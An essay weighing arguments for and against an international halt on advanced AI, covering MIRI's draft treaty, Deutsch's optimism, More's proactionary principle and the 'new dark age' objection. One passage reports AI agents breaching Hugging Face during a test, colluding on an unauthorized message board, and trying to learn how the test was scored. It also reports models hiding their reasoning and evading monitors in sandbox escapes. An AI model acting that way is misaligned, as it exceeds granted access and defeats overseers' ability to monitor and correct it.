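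Kraus replies that evolution had no engineer who could stop the process, test the results and make changes. AI developers do this all the time, so they should be able to do better than evolution, though nobody knows by how much.

The reviewer for The Argument accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals could kill everyone, and considers this the strongest part of the book. The reviewer is less sure that it would have such goals. Perhaps developers could build something that was superhumanly good at answering questions and had no other goals, a possibility the book hardly discusses. But companies probably won't settle for that, because they want AI employees that can carry out long projects by themselves.

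Even if the whole argument is right, it doesn't follow that the ban has to start now, since people could wait for clearer signs of danger. As The Argument presents it, Yudkowsky answers that if a plane had an even chance of crashing, everyone would want it grounded before engineers investigated. This is persuasive if the danger is anywhere near that high, which many experts dispute, and if the last safe moment to stop could pass unnoticed. The reviewer found the book weakest on this last point, the claim that a laboratory might accidentally create superintelligence overnight.

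*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* tells the story of Sable, an AI that can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous mathematical problem from 1859, by the end of its training and goes on to take over the world. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the hypothesis found with the company's Claude, as Common Dreams reported. No takeover followed, so an AI can be brilliant at mathematics without seizing power, though the announcement came only 14 months after the book was published.

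### MIRI's draft treaty

Scher and colleagues published their draft in November 2025. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and could each veto its technical decisions. The authors think that if the United States paused alone, it might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. The main limits on training and hardware are these:

| Activity | Rule |
| --- | --- |
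| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training an existing model further with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Other training with more than 10²² operations | Allowed if American and Chinese inspectors approve, and only with methods on an approved list |
| Training with fewer than 10²² operations | Allowed without approval |
| Owning a cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

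The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI data centres, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the chip limit would affect few private individuals. It also helps enforce the training limits. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with a small undeclared cluster could do training that is supposed to be monitored, but would find it hard to reach the banned level.

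The ban on training has a low threshold. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the threshold. The pause in the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would have a threshold ten times higher.

People could keep using all those models, and developers could still build AI for particular jobs, such as diagnosing diseases. Factories could go on making AI chips, though inspectors would track each chip from the factory to its data centre.

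In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it fairly safe to let people run existing models, because those models did not seem able to do much AI research. But Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said in November 2026 that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams. If they can, inspectors would have to watch what people do with AI as well as how they train it. Scher and colleagues admit that this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

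The draft also restricts research on better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training it on scattered computers, advances in making AI chips, and more efficient chip designs. An international office would decide which of this work to prohibit and which to allow under supervision. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. People who made a forbidden discovery by accident would have a secure way to report it.

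To check that countries complied, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and the office could monitor where researchers worked and place auditors inside some organizations. The paper argues that this is feasible because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, although about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences.

The halt could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift it once research on making AI pursue the goals people intend, known as alignment, has had years of success and experts agree on which methods work. They would probably also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored project to develop AI from then on. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they think it might not be long enough.

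### Why limits on computing power aren't enough

Scher and colleagues think restricting research is necessary because AI improves through better methods as well as more computing power. They call such restrictions "controversial and normally a bad idea". A treaty that limited only training would be simpler and would leave researchers free to think and publish, but AI would go on improving through better methods.

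By one estimate, the computation needed to train an AI to a given level has been falling about threefold each year. Suppose a treaty limits training runs to 10²⁴ operations and research continues at that pace. After *n* years, a training run at the limit will produce an AI that would have taken 3ⁿ × 10²⁴ operations when the treaty began. That is about 240 times the limit after five years, or 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations, and about 59,000 times the limit after ten years, or 5.9 × 10²⁸ operations.

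Governments could instead keep lowering the limit, as Yudkowsky proposed in 2023. To hold AI at its original level, they would have to cut the limit to about 4 × 10²¹ operations after five years, which is below the point where the draft requires any monitoring. After ten years the limit would be about 1.7 × 10¹⁹, which a single H100 could reach in five hours. Inspectors would have to watch individual chips and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

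Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to almost two years of progress at the usual rate. Inspectors would see steady progress coming but might get no warning of another jump. Researchers might also find a way to build AI without deep learning, the training of large neural networks that developers now rely on, and that method might need far fewer chips.

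The threefold figure comes from a period when companies could test their ideas on ever larger models. If a treaty stopped them from doing that, progress would probably slow even without a ban on research. But if the computation needed fell by a factor of only 1.5 each year, the fixed limit would still allow the equivalent of a training run almost 60 times larger after ten years.

A better objection is that a research ban is much harder to verify than a limit on training. Inspectors can find a large data centre from its size and electricity use, but Scher and colleagues admit that a few people with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a new kind of AI. Chip limits would do little to stop those people, so the treaty would depend on the research ban in the cases where it would be hardest to enforce.

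### Whether safety research needs advanced AI

Some researchers oppose a halt because they expect to learn how to make AI safe by working with advanced systems. Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that engineers rarely get anything complicated right the first time, so they have to try an idea, see what goes wrong and correct it. During a pause, she argued, alignment researchers could only test their ideas on old models.

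Belrose thought something like this had already happened. Before OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing close to a general AI to study. They mostly produced theory, which Belrose thought did little good, and some of which he considered misleading. It may also be impossible to stop other AI research without stopping alignment research. When developers trained language models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, the models became both better behaved and more useful.

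Belrose also worried that a pause could lead to a sudden jump in capability. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, developers can use a model they have tested thoroughly to help them check the next one. But chips would probably keep improving during a pause. At the rate Belrose assumed, the same money would buy 16 times as much computing power after ten years. When the pause ended, developers could use all of that improvement at once.

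MIRI's draft partly addresses the worry about chips, because it would restrict chip research and let the coalition limit how many chips factories make. If a halt began now, researchers could still spend years studying models much better than GPT-4.

Under a ban, alignment researchers would have no stronger AI to test their ideas on. In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred favour a long-lasting ban but concede that it might stall alignment research. Governments might even ban alignment research too, for fear that it would lead to more powerful AI. The two philosophers want labour movements to lead the campaign for a ban, and think these movements may be able to tell alignment research from work that makes AI more powerful.

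Yudkowsky and Soares answer that lessons from today's AI won't apply to superintelligence. They argue that researchers can safely test an AI only if it couldn't kill them if the test failed. In online notes to their book, which Kraus quotes, they say that such an AI "is operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on these tests to testing a spacecraft only on Earth and expecting it to survive near Mars.

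Developers also hope to use AI for alignment research. Scher and colleagues think an early general AI may not be clever enough to solve the problem quickly. A more capable one would have a better chance, but people would have to trust its work before they knew how to make such a system trustworthy.

Kraus objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain why there should be a sharp break between AI that is safe to test and AI that could kill everyone. If AI improves gradually, methods that work on one generation have a good chance of working on the next. So the dispute depends largely on whether AI will improve in jumps, which both Belrose and Yudkowsky consider very dangerous. But gradual progress wouldn't entirely remove the problem, because some model would still be the first that could take over, and nobody could have tested how a model behaves with that power.

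Advocates of a ban gained new evidence in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by the independent evaluator METR (August 2026), found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored, a goal nobody had given them.

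In December the UK AI Security Institute (2026) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning. When researchers told models to escape weak simulated sandboxes (closed test environments), recent models more often got past a monitor with access only to their actions.

This evidence suggests that advanced AI is getting harder to oversee, and so that working with it isn't enough to make it safe. But researchers learned that oversight was getting harder by testing the newest models, and they probably couldn't have learned it from GPT-4.

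## The case that stopping the growth of knowledge is itself the danger

Belrose opposed an AI pause because engineers learn to make things safe by building them and correcting what goes wrong. David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who helped found quantum computing, makes a much broader version of this argument in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He thinks people always face dangers they haven't noticed yet, and that only new knowledge can protect them. If he is right, halting research is dangerous too.

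### Deutsch's principle of optimism

Deutsch's principle of optimism is that "all evils are caused by insufficient knowledge". In *The Principle of Optimism*, which closes the book's ninth chapter, he offers this as an explanation of why people fail, not as a promise that they will succeed. On this view, when a patient dies of a disease that nobody can cure, it is because doctors didn't know enough in time, and no god or law of nature made the death inevitable.

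He derives the principle from physics, in a passage quoted by *Book Review*, a long summary of the book. If no technology could ever bring about some physical change, such as turning a sick body into a healthy one, no matter what people knew, that would be a testable regularity in nature. It would therefore have an explanation, which would be a law of nature or follow from one. So either the laws of nature forbid a change, or someone with the right knowledge could achieve it. No law forbids curing cancer or deflecting an asteroid, so by this argument only a lack of knowledge can prevent us from doing either.

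The ignorance Deutsch has in mind includes ignorance about morals and politics. He would presumably blame a nuclear war on not knowing how to keep the peace, while others might blame it on knowing too much physics. But the knowledge of physics came first. Martin Rees, an astrophysicist who debated Deutsch in *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (2015), was optimistic about technology and pessimistic about politics. Someone who shares both attitudes can accept Deutsch's principle and still want to slow physics research until political knowledge catches up.

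The principle also leaves open whether people will solve a problem before it kills them. Deutsch told Harris (2016), in *Surviving the Cosmos*, that there is no guarantee that civilization or the human species will survive. In Jordan's *2011-08-29 David Deutsch radio interview on KERA's "Think" with Krys Boyd (transcript)* (2012), a listener suggested that a nuclear war, an asteroid or a disease might strike before people were ready. Deutsch agreed that this could happen and concluded that people need to make progress quickly.

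Slowing research would leave people less safe from an asteroid, which arrives on the same day however much they know. But an engineered virus can't arrive until somebody learns to make it, so slowing that research would delay the threat as well as the defence. People would be safer only if it delayed the threat more than the defence.

### Blind pessimism and static societies

Deutsch calls avoiding everything not known to be safe "blind pessimism", and he equates it with the precautionary principle. He also rejects blind optimism, which means acting as if one knew that nothing would go wrong. Forrester (2019), in *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper*, quotes Deutsch's remark that nobody seriously advocates either as a universal policy. The campaigners against superintelligence would leave most of science alone, but in AI they come close to blind pessimism when they say that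 developers must prove a system safe before building it.

Deutsch mainly faults blind pessimists for assuming that the present is safe. Invaders, plagues or natural disasters destroyed most past civilizations. He argues that nearly all of them could have survived with a little more knowledge, such as better farming, weapons, hygiene or political institutions, and that very few, if any, could have saved themselves by being more careful about new inventions. Our own knowledge probably has dangerous gaps too, so he thinks a truly cautious person would innovate.

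He divides societies into dynamic ones, which improve by letting people criticize existing ideas, and static ones, which stay the same by suppressing criticism. One of his static societies is Easter Island, as Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity* reports. The broadcaster David Attenborough thought that its people had ruined a magnificent civilization by destroying their environment. Deutsch prefers the view of the mathematician Jacob Bronowski, who blamed their inability to change. (Archaeologists now dispute that the society collapsed before Europeans arrived. Slave raids and smallpox nearly emptied the island in the 1860s.)

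In the radio interview he went further, saying that any kind of stasis "is bound to end in catastrophe". About 99.9% of all species are extinct, including humanity's closest relatives. He said they died out because they had lived sustainably.

History supports him less than he suggests. By his own account, Athens and Florence were dynamic societies whose golden ages ended within a few generations, while static societies lasted much longer. Athens also lost the Peloponnesian War to Sparta, his model of a static society. He can answer that the Athenians still knew too little, and a better understanding of disease would certainly have helped them in the plague of 430 BC. But if so, a society that has started to make progress may be in more danger, for a while, than one that never started.

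Also, no society before 1945 had an invention that might destroy civilization, the kind that worries the campaigners, so caution about such inventions could not have saved anyone before then.

Deutsch doesn't say how soon stasis leads to catastrophe, which is what matters most for a temporary halt. A typical mammal species lasts very roughly a million years, or 10,000 centuries. If humans faced the same natural risk, their chance of extinction would be about 1 in 10,000 per century. Smaller disasters, such as pandemics, are far more frequent. But the risk of extinction, judged by the fate of other species, is a strong reason not to stop research forever and hardly any reason not to stop it for twenty years.

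### Why nobody can pick out the useful knowledge in advance

Deutsch thinks nobody can know which research a government doesn't need, so a government couldn't reliably avoid stasis by halting only that research. He gave an example in a 2023 podcast, Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. If you had asked people in 1900 what they would need to know to produce plenty of electricity in 2000, nobody would have mentioned the uranium atom.

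A planner in 1900 would have paid for better steam engines and batteries. Henri Becquerel had discovered radioactivity only four years earlier, while checking whether glowing uranium salts gave off X-rays, and he wasn't looking for a source of power. By 2000, nuclear reactors were producing about a sixth of the world's electricity.

Deutsch used this example in an argument about AI. The psychologist Steven Pinker had suggested that people could build a powerful AI that simply pursued the goals they set. Deutsch replied that a machine built in 1900 that could not think of uranium would never have invented nuclear power. His reasoning applies just as well to scientists banned from studying uranium.

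Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher whom Deutsch follows, had made a general argument of this kind in the 1950s:

1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will come to know, because anyone who could would know it already.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

If this is right, it counts against forecasts of benefit as much as forecasts of harm. A planner in 1900 couldn't have foreseen nuclear power stations or the bombing of Hiroshima, both of which came from the same discoveries.

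Deutsch can reply that he isn't forecasting any particular benefit. He points out that when President Kennedy proposed going to the moon, the spacecraft needed alloys that nobody had invented. People reasonably expected the project to succeed because they understood the problem and knew of no law of nature that ruled it out. Deutsch expects new problems to keep coming and thinks only knowledge can solve them, whatever that knowledge turns out to be. But Bostrom doesn't forecast any particular black ball either, only that people who keep drawing from the urn will probably find one.

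So unpredictability alone can't settle whether to halt a line of research. What people already know about it matters more. Deutsch distinguishes prophecy, which ignores the growth of knowledge, from prediction, which draws conclusions from a good explanation. Virologists who expect a deadly flu strain to kill more people if it spreads more easily are making a prediction. In 1900, a claim that uranium would one day destroy cities would have been a prophecy, even though it would have come true. People who disagree about superintelligence disagree partly about whether warnings of doom are predictions or prophecies. Deutsch considers them prophecies and thinks that putting a number on the probability of doom is meaningless.

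### Mistakes that leave no survivors

Popper held that nobody can prove a theory true. Knowledge grows when people guess, look for mistakes in their guesses and replace the bad ones. He took the same approach to politics, where he thought the important question was how people can remove bad rulers without violence, rather than who should rule. Deutsch turned this into a moral rule, which *Book Review* quotes: "Thou shalt not close off the paths for error-correction."

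The difficulty with this argument is that somebody has to survive an error to correct it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who writes about probability and risk, compares some technological dangers to a gambler's loss of his whole fortune, after which he can't return to the game. He thinks that when such a risk threatens the public, the people proposing the action should have to show that it is safe.

Forrester answers Taleb on Deutsch's behalf. He argues that any of our present ideas may be wrong, and that there is no upper limit to the harm a mistake can do. If there were a limit, we could be certain of being right whenever more than that was at stake, but we can never be certain. So a society that stops inventing may already be making the mistake that will destroy it, and its only protection is to get better at finding mistakes. His example is the Black Death, a natural plague that killed between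 30 and 60% of Europe's people. He thinks people should learn to manipulate genes partly so they can stop the next plague.

This argument shows that both continuing and halting research can end in ruin, but not that the dangers are equal. Because there is no upper limit on how much harm a mistake can do, the next experiment could be fatal. Someone still has to compare the two dangers in each case.

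A better reply is that people don't have to suffer a disaster to learn from it. Popper said that we can "let our theories die in our place". Manhattan Project physicists did this when they calculated, before the first test, that an atomic explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. If the calculation had come out differently, they could have abandoned the theory that the bomb was safe to test without anyone dying. But this works only if critics finish before somebody runs the experiment, which is a reason to pause when they need more time. It also works badly where theory is poor, as it is for AI.

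A review of Deutsch's book in The New York Review of Books suggests another way to leave survivors. People who want to try dangerous new possibilities could move far enough into space that their failures wouldn't endanger those who stayed on Earth. People could then learn by trial and error again, at least from accidents whose effects couldn't reach Earth.

Deutsch tells a story that also supports the other side. A king condemns a man to death, and the man wins a reprieve by promising to teach the king's horse to talk within a year. When a fellow prisoner asks why he made such a hopeless bargain, the man answers that a lot can happen in a year: the king might die, or the horse might talk. Deutsch admires him for staying open to solutions he can't yet imagine. But the man's bargain delayed an irreversible event, and supporters of an AI pause want to do the same for the same reason.

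Popper's standard therefore rules out less than Deutsch's followers might hope. Extinction would end all error correction, and so would a permanent ban that nobody was allowed to question. But people could correct a mistaken moratorium if they were free to criticize and lift it, although this would come too late for anyone who had already died for lack of what the research would have found.

### More's reply to Joy

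Max More attacked Joy's proposal on different grounds. He helped lead the Extropy Institute, a think tank that wanted people to use technology to overcome their biological limits. His *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, published in May 2000, argues that relinquishment is both unworkable and unethical.

More put the chance of a successful worldwide relinquishment at practically zero. He argued that six billion people would never agree to give up technologies that could cure their diseases or defend their countries, and that the world had failed to stop nuclear weapons from spreading even though they are terrifying and fairly easy to detect. He thought a partial halt would be worse than none, because it would disarm responsible people and leave the power with those "full of hatred, resentment, and authoritarian ambition".

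More did accept some voluntary limits where a safer method exists. Drexler, for example, had recommended designing nanomachines that stop working without some rare ingredient. But More expected reckless developers to refuse even this, so he wanted open societies to speed up and work on defences, including ways to limit a runaway superintelligent AI.

This objection is strong when rivals could make the discovery on their own. But if they would mostly copy it, as Joy expected with biological weapons, an open society that speeds up its research arms its enemies as well. More's nuclear example is also weaker than it looks, because many countries that could have built nuclear weapons never did.

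More's moral objection compares Joy's argument to Pascal's wager. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because they would lose little by believing and might lose eternity by not believing. Joy's argument, More said, works only if relinquishment would do little harm. In More's view, it would do enormous harm, because billions of people would go on dying of diseases that genetics and nanotechnology might cure. He called ageing and death the "serial extinction of humanity".

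This is a powerful reminder of the harm a halt could do, but it fails as a comparison. When people die one at a time, others survive who may eventually find the cure, whereas an extinction would leave nobody to look for it.

More went further than Deutsch's argument requires. He wrote that even if relinquishment improved the odds of survival, that would not make it the most ethical choice for people who value the unfettered search for knowledge. A person may reasonably risk their own life for knowledge, but More's view would let researchers risk everyone else's as well, which Jonas said nobody may do. It is also an odd way to value the search for knowledge, since the search would end if everyone who could continue it died.

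### The proactionary principle

In 2004 More turned his criticisms into a rule, which he called the proactionary principle. He complained that under the precautionary principle, people who want to block an innovation need only raise the slightest possibility of harm. He also thought governments could use the precautionary principle to protect their own industries, and cited the European Commission's restrictions on American and Canadian beef from cattle treated with growth hormones.

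The proactionary principle starts from people's freedom to innovate. Under it, anyone who proposes a restriction should count the benefits it would prevent as well as the harms it would avert, take natural risks as seriously as technological ones, and deal with proven dangers before hypothetical ones. They should restrict an activity only if the harm would be severe and is reasonably likely, and then only in proportion to the risk.

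So More's principle permits some halts, probably including one on research that was likely to start a deadly epidemic. It differs most from Jonas's rule when the chance of total disaster is small or unknown. Jonas would give up the technology, while More would let it continue until the harm looked reasonably likely. More's approach is sensible for most products. A government can withdraw a bad drug, for example, after the first reports of harm. But there would be no first reports of extinction, so people would have to judge its likelihood entirely in advance. Someone who agrees with Deutsch that nobody can estimate such a probability can't apply More's test to the cases that matter most.

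### Whether one halt makes a society static

Nearly every country forbids experiments on people without their consent. Scientists have surely learned less as a result, but the countries with these laws haven't become static. Molecular biology also kept growing after biologists gave up certain recombinant DNA experiments in the 1970s. Deutsch defines a static society as one that suppresses criticism and change in general, whereas a society that openly argues about one prohibition is practicing criticism.

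Deutsch has two good replies. First, his uranium example shows that a halt in one field can prevent discoveries in another. This matters more for AI than for most subjects, since researchers in many other sciences use it. Second, he thinks Western civilization is unstable, still somewhere between the static societies of the past and a fully dynamic one. He guesses that every earlier enlightenment soon ended, so a small step backwards might be riskier than it looks.

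How a government treats critics of a halt probably matters more than the size of the field. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid anyone to publish or teach the research it prohibits. If forbidden work showed that the ban was unnecessary, the researchers might have no legal way to tell the public. The ban would then prevent its own correction, as static societies do. A treaty could partly avoid this by letting independent scientists see the forbidden results and publish their conclusions.

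### The exception that Deutsch and Pinker allowed

In the 2023 dialogue, Walker asked both men whether they could name a technology it would be reasonable to halt or slow. Pinker, who had defended progress at length in *Enlightenment Now*, suggested gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses, which gives a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily. He said that its harms might outweigh its benefits, and that people should judge each case separately. Deutsch agreed that there could be an argument for a moratorium on this research "under some circumstances", but added that bad actors would ignore it if they could gain a military advantage.

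The concession was tentative, but it contradicts the absolute form of the view. If knowledge were always worth pursuing because nobody can say what will be needed, virology would always be worth pursuing too, since a gain-of-function experiment might reveal how to stop the next pandemic. Once Deutsch allows that the danger could outweigh this possibility, he has to compare dangers and benefits field by field, like the supporters of a halt, though he can still demand much better evidence than they do.

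Pinker also doubted that dangerous inventions are inevitable. He asked whether anyone would have built nuclear weapons without the war against the Nazis and the huge expense of the Manhattan Project. Perhaps weapons that set off tsunamis were also possible, and nobody built them because no government paid for the work. If so, societies can sometimes avoid a technology by not funding it. Deutsch thought that somebody would have built nuclear weapons by 2023, because physicists already knew how much energy uranium held. He said that not building them would have delayed other countries for only a limited time, and that the cost of catching up would have kept falling.

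Neither man would extend the exception to AI. Deutsch called fears of AI doom a passing fashion and said he saw no sign of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant a machine that could create new explanations as people do. He compared AGI safety research to research on starship safety, since nobody knew what technology AGI or starships would use.

That was the situation in 2023, but Demis Hassabis now expects AGI within two to three years, according to Mint's *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He means a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain, which may be less than Deutsch requires. *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that in June 2026 he still thought AI couldn't form a genuinely new concept, and doubted that it could have found relativity from the evidence Einstein had.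 AI can already prove abstract mathematical conjectures, according to Mint, but that is a different task from inventing a theory.

Deutsch thought AGI could be dangerous. He expected AGIs to be people with rights, and said the most likely route to disaster was a revolt by AGIs that humans had enslaved. He wanted humans to bring AGIs into society and teach them its traditions of criticism, and did not propose a ban. Once AGI was close, he said, it would be "imperative to tweak our laws" so that AGIs didn't become enemies of civilization.

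## The new dark age objection and the Enlightenment

Deutsch calls societies that suppress new ideas "static". Other critics of a halt say, more dramatically, that it would bring a new dark age. They often add that it would betray the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement whose thinkers urged people to rely on reason and evidence instead of tradition and authority. No single author invented this objection, and the writers who made the phrase "new dark age" famous mostly meant something else by it.

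### Three meanings of a new dark age

The narrator of H. P. Lovecraft's 1928 horror story *The Call of Cthulhu* fears that scientists will one day put their separate findings together and see how frightful humanity's position in the universe is. People would then either go mad or flee into "the peace and safety of a new dark age". Lovecraft presents this dark age as a refuge that people would choose because knowing the truth is worse. The narrator has already glimpsed the truth by connecting an old newspaper item with a dead professor's notes. He promises never to help anyone else make the connection, and he thinks the professor would have destroyed the notes if he had lived longer.

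Winston Churchill feared a new dark age imposed by a conqueror. As France fell in June 1940, he warned in his *Speech before Commons* (1940) that if Britain failed too, the whole world would fall into a dark age made crueller, and perhaps longer, by "perverted science". A Nazi empire would have continued research and used the results to stay in power. That danger is closer to what campaigners for an AI ban fear than to what their critics fear.

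In *New Dark Age* (2018), the artist and writer James Bridle uses the title phrase for "a world of ever-increasing incomprehension", in which people have more information than ever and understand less. The White Review's *James Bridle's 'New Dark Age'* traces the title to Lovecraft and describes one of the book's examples. Software arranges the goods in Amazon's warehouses in an order that no employee can follow, and workers walk where handheld devices direct them. Bridle blames the abundance of knowledge for destroying the value people placed on it, in a passage quoted in NEXT Conference's *Light and Darkness* (2019). But Bridle does not call for a halt, and writes that "Nothing here is an argument against technology".

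### How the phrase reached the AI debate

In November 2023 Bostrom told the website UnHerd that it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI. He had started "slightly worrying" that people might become too afraid of it. He said the stigma around AI could grow until nobody dared to say anything good about it, and that a permanent ban, which he called a "permafrost", could follow. He thought this unlikely, and he still wanted people to worry somewhat more about AI than they did.

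He also explained why the order of inventions matters. Suppose that advanced biotechnology, nanotechnology and superintelligence each carry a 10% risk of extinction. If superintelligence comes last, humanity has to survive all three, and its chance of survival is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. If superintelligence comes first and then protects people from the other two, the chance of survival is 90%. Bostrom added that people need time to prepare for AI, so this isn't an argument for building it as fast as possible.

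The Daily Beast's *AI Doomers Are Starting to Admit It* called Bostrom's interview an "about-face" and said he feared "a dark age of technological stagnation". The phrase was the article's, not his. In *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that Bostrom had spent about 80% of the interview warning about existential risk. Mowshowitz also quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who wrote in 2022 that MIRI's leaders thought never building AGI would be "the worst catastrophe in history". Even the best-known campaigners for a ban therefore agree with their critics that a permanent halt would be terrible. They think a permanent halt is much less likely than extinction, and Mowshowitz put the chance of one at under 10%.

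*The AI Debate* appeared in 2026 on Human Progress, a website that promotes technological progress. The essay begins with a joke popular among AI researchers, a drawing of a Lovecraft monster called a Shoggoth in a smiley-face mask. The monster is the language model, and the mask is the training that makes it polite. The essay argues that Yudkowsky shares Lovecraft's horror of discovery, so it is "apt, if hyperbolic" to say he would have humanity flee into a new dark age. It calls his proposals "explicit calls to destroy knowledge and halt its growth".

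The comparison misses an important difference between Lovecraft's narrator, who is harmed by knowing the truth, and Yudkowsky, who fears what a machine might do. Yudkowsky thinks AI is dangerous largely because people understand it so badly, and he wants them to understand it much better before they build more. But the essay is right that his policy would stop some knowledge from growing, which is an intended effect of MIRI's treaty.

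### LeCun, Andreessen and Thiel

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, attacked the six-month pause soon after the Future of Life Institute proposed it in 2023. In a conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng, published as *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, he said that delaying research and development looked to him like "a new wave of obscurantism". Obscurantism means deliberately keeping people from knowledge. LeCun was content for governments to regulate products, as they do with cars and drugs, but he objected to limits on research.

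Later in the same conversation, however, LeCun said that OpenAI's work on GPT-4 was product development, not research. Few laboratories could have attempted anything more powerful than GPT-4, so by his account the pause would have interrupted mostly product development. He was willing to see such work regulated, but only after a small trial had shown real harm.

By 2026 LeCun had left Meta and was mostly attacking limits on who may use a model. At the VivaTech fair in Paris that June, he accused Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* quotes him as calling anyone who blocked the technology as dangerous "a medieval obscurantist". At the fair he also criticized the US government for keeping foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, saying "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no", according to TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable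 and Mythos bans* (2026).

NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reported that on November 22 LeCun compared Amodei to Ottoman rulers who banned the printing press. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", which anyone can download and run. Someone could agree with LeCun about all of this and still want to stop companies from training a superintelligence.

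The investor Marc Andreessen made a harsher accusation in a 2023 manifesto. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* quotes him as saying that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives" and that preventing AI from saving people is "a form of murder". He mentions car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire as causes of death that AI could fix. A long enough slowdown probably would lead to deaths. But murder is intentional killing, and people who support a pause because they think it will save lives don't intend to kill anyone. If causing foreseeable deaths counted as murder, people who sped up AI would also be murderers whenever it killed someone.

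Peter Thiel, another investor, gave a series of lectures in 2025 about the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition appears before the end of the world. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is 'Someone Like' This AI Doomer* quotes recordings that The Washington Post obtained. In the first lecture, on September 15, Thiel said that in this century the Antichrist would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", someone like Yudkowsky or the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg. Yudkowsky doesn't want to stop all science, and Thiel had reason to know this, because he had started funding Yudkowsky's institute in 2005.

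### What happened to the printing press

LeCun's comparison with printing is the most detailed historical argument any of the three has offered. In the 2023 version, he said the Catholic Church resisted the press because it would destroy society. He conceded that in a sense it did, since it led to Protestantism and a couple of centuries of religious wars, but he said it also spread science and democracy. The Ottoman Empire stopped the press, he said, and became "an intellectual backwater".

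Historians would correct the story that the Church tried to abolish the printing press. The Church was one of the first customers for printing. Johannes Gutenberg was printing indulgences by 1455, around the time he finished his Bible, and Italy's first press was in a monastery. Church authorities later tried to control what people printed by making printers apply for licences, and in 1559 the Pope issued a list of forbidden books.

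The historian Kathryn Schwartz found no good evidence that Ottoman sultans banned printing in 1485 and 1515, though many writers have repeated the claim (*Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, 2017). Jewish refugees from Spain were printing Hebrew books in Constantinople by the early 1500s, but printing in Arabic script came late. NDTV mentions a press in Aleppo in 1706, and in 1727 the sultan authorized Ibrahim Müteferrika to open one in Constantinople. Müteferrika printed only 17 works before his death, so weak demand and a thriving trade in handwritten books may have mattered more than any prohibition.

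LeCun could have used a better Ottoman example of a halt imposed out of superstition. In the 1570s Sultan Murad III paid for a large observatory in Constantinople, and in 1580 he had it demolished, apparently in part because religious advisers thought that prying into the heavens brought misfortune. The empire had no comparable observatory for almost 300 years.

A press also copies only what somebody has already written. At VivaTech, LeCun said that language models likewise spread knowledge rather than generate it. That looks out of date, because mathematicians now use language models to look for new results, as Anthropic's Levent Alpöge did before announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. So stopping AI could lose us more knowledge than stopping the press would have. But the comparison also becomes less reassuring, because AI has broken into another company's computers,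 which a press can't do. And although the religious wars killed millions, they were not existential catastrophes in Bostrom's terms, because they left survivors who could go on reading, printing and arguing.

### Whether a halt would cause general stagnation

The new dark age objection combines four claims that could be true or false independently:

- A halt in one field would lead to stagnation in general.
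- It would suppress free inquiry.
- The fear behind it is superstition.
- It would give censors authority over knowledge.

The original Dark Ages are poor evidence for general stagnation. The Italian poet Petrarch popularized the idea in the fourteenth century, when he complained that literature had been in darkness since the fall of Rome. Enlightenment writers turned this into an accusation against the medieval Church. Most historians now avoid the term or use it only for a few centuries that left little writing. Western Europe did become much poorer after Rome fell, as Bryan Ward-Perkins shows in *The Fall of Rome and the End of Civilization* (2005) with evidence such as pottery, roof tiles and the size of cattle. But invasion, civil war and the collapse of trade explain the decline much better than any ban on research. Meanwhile, scholars in ninth-century Baghdad were translating Greek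 science and developing algebra.

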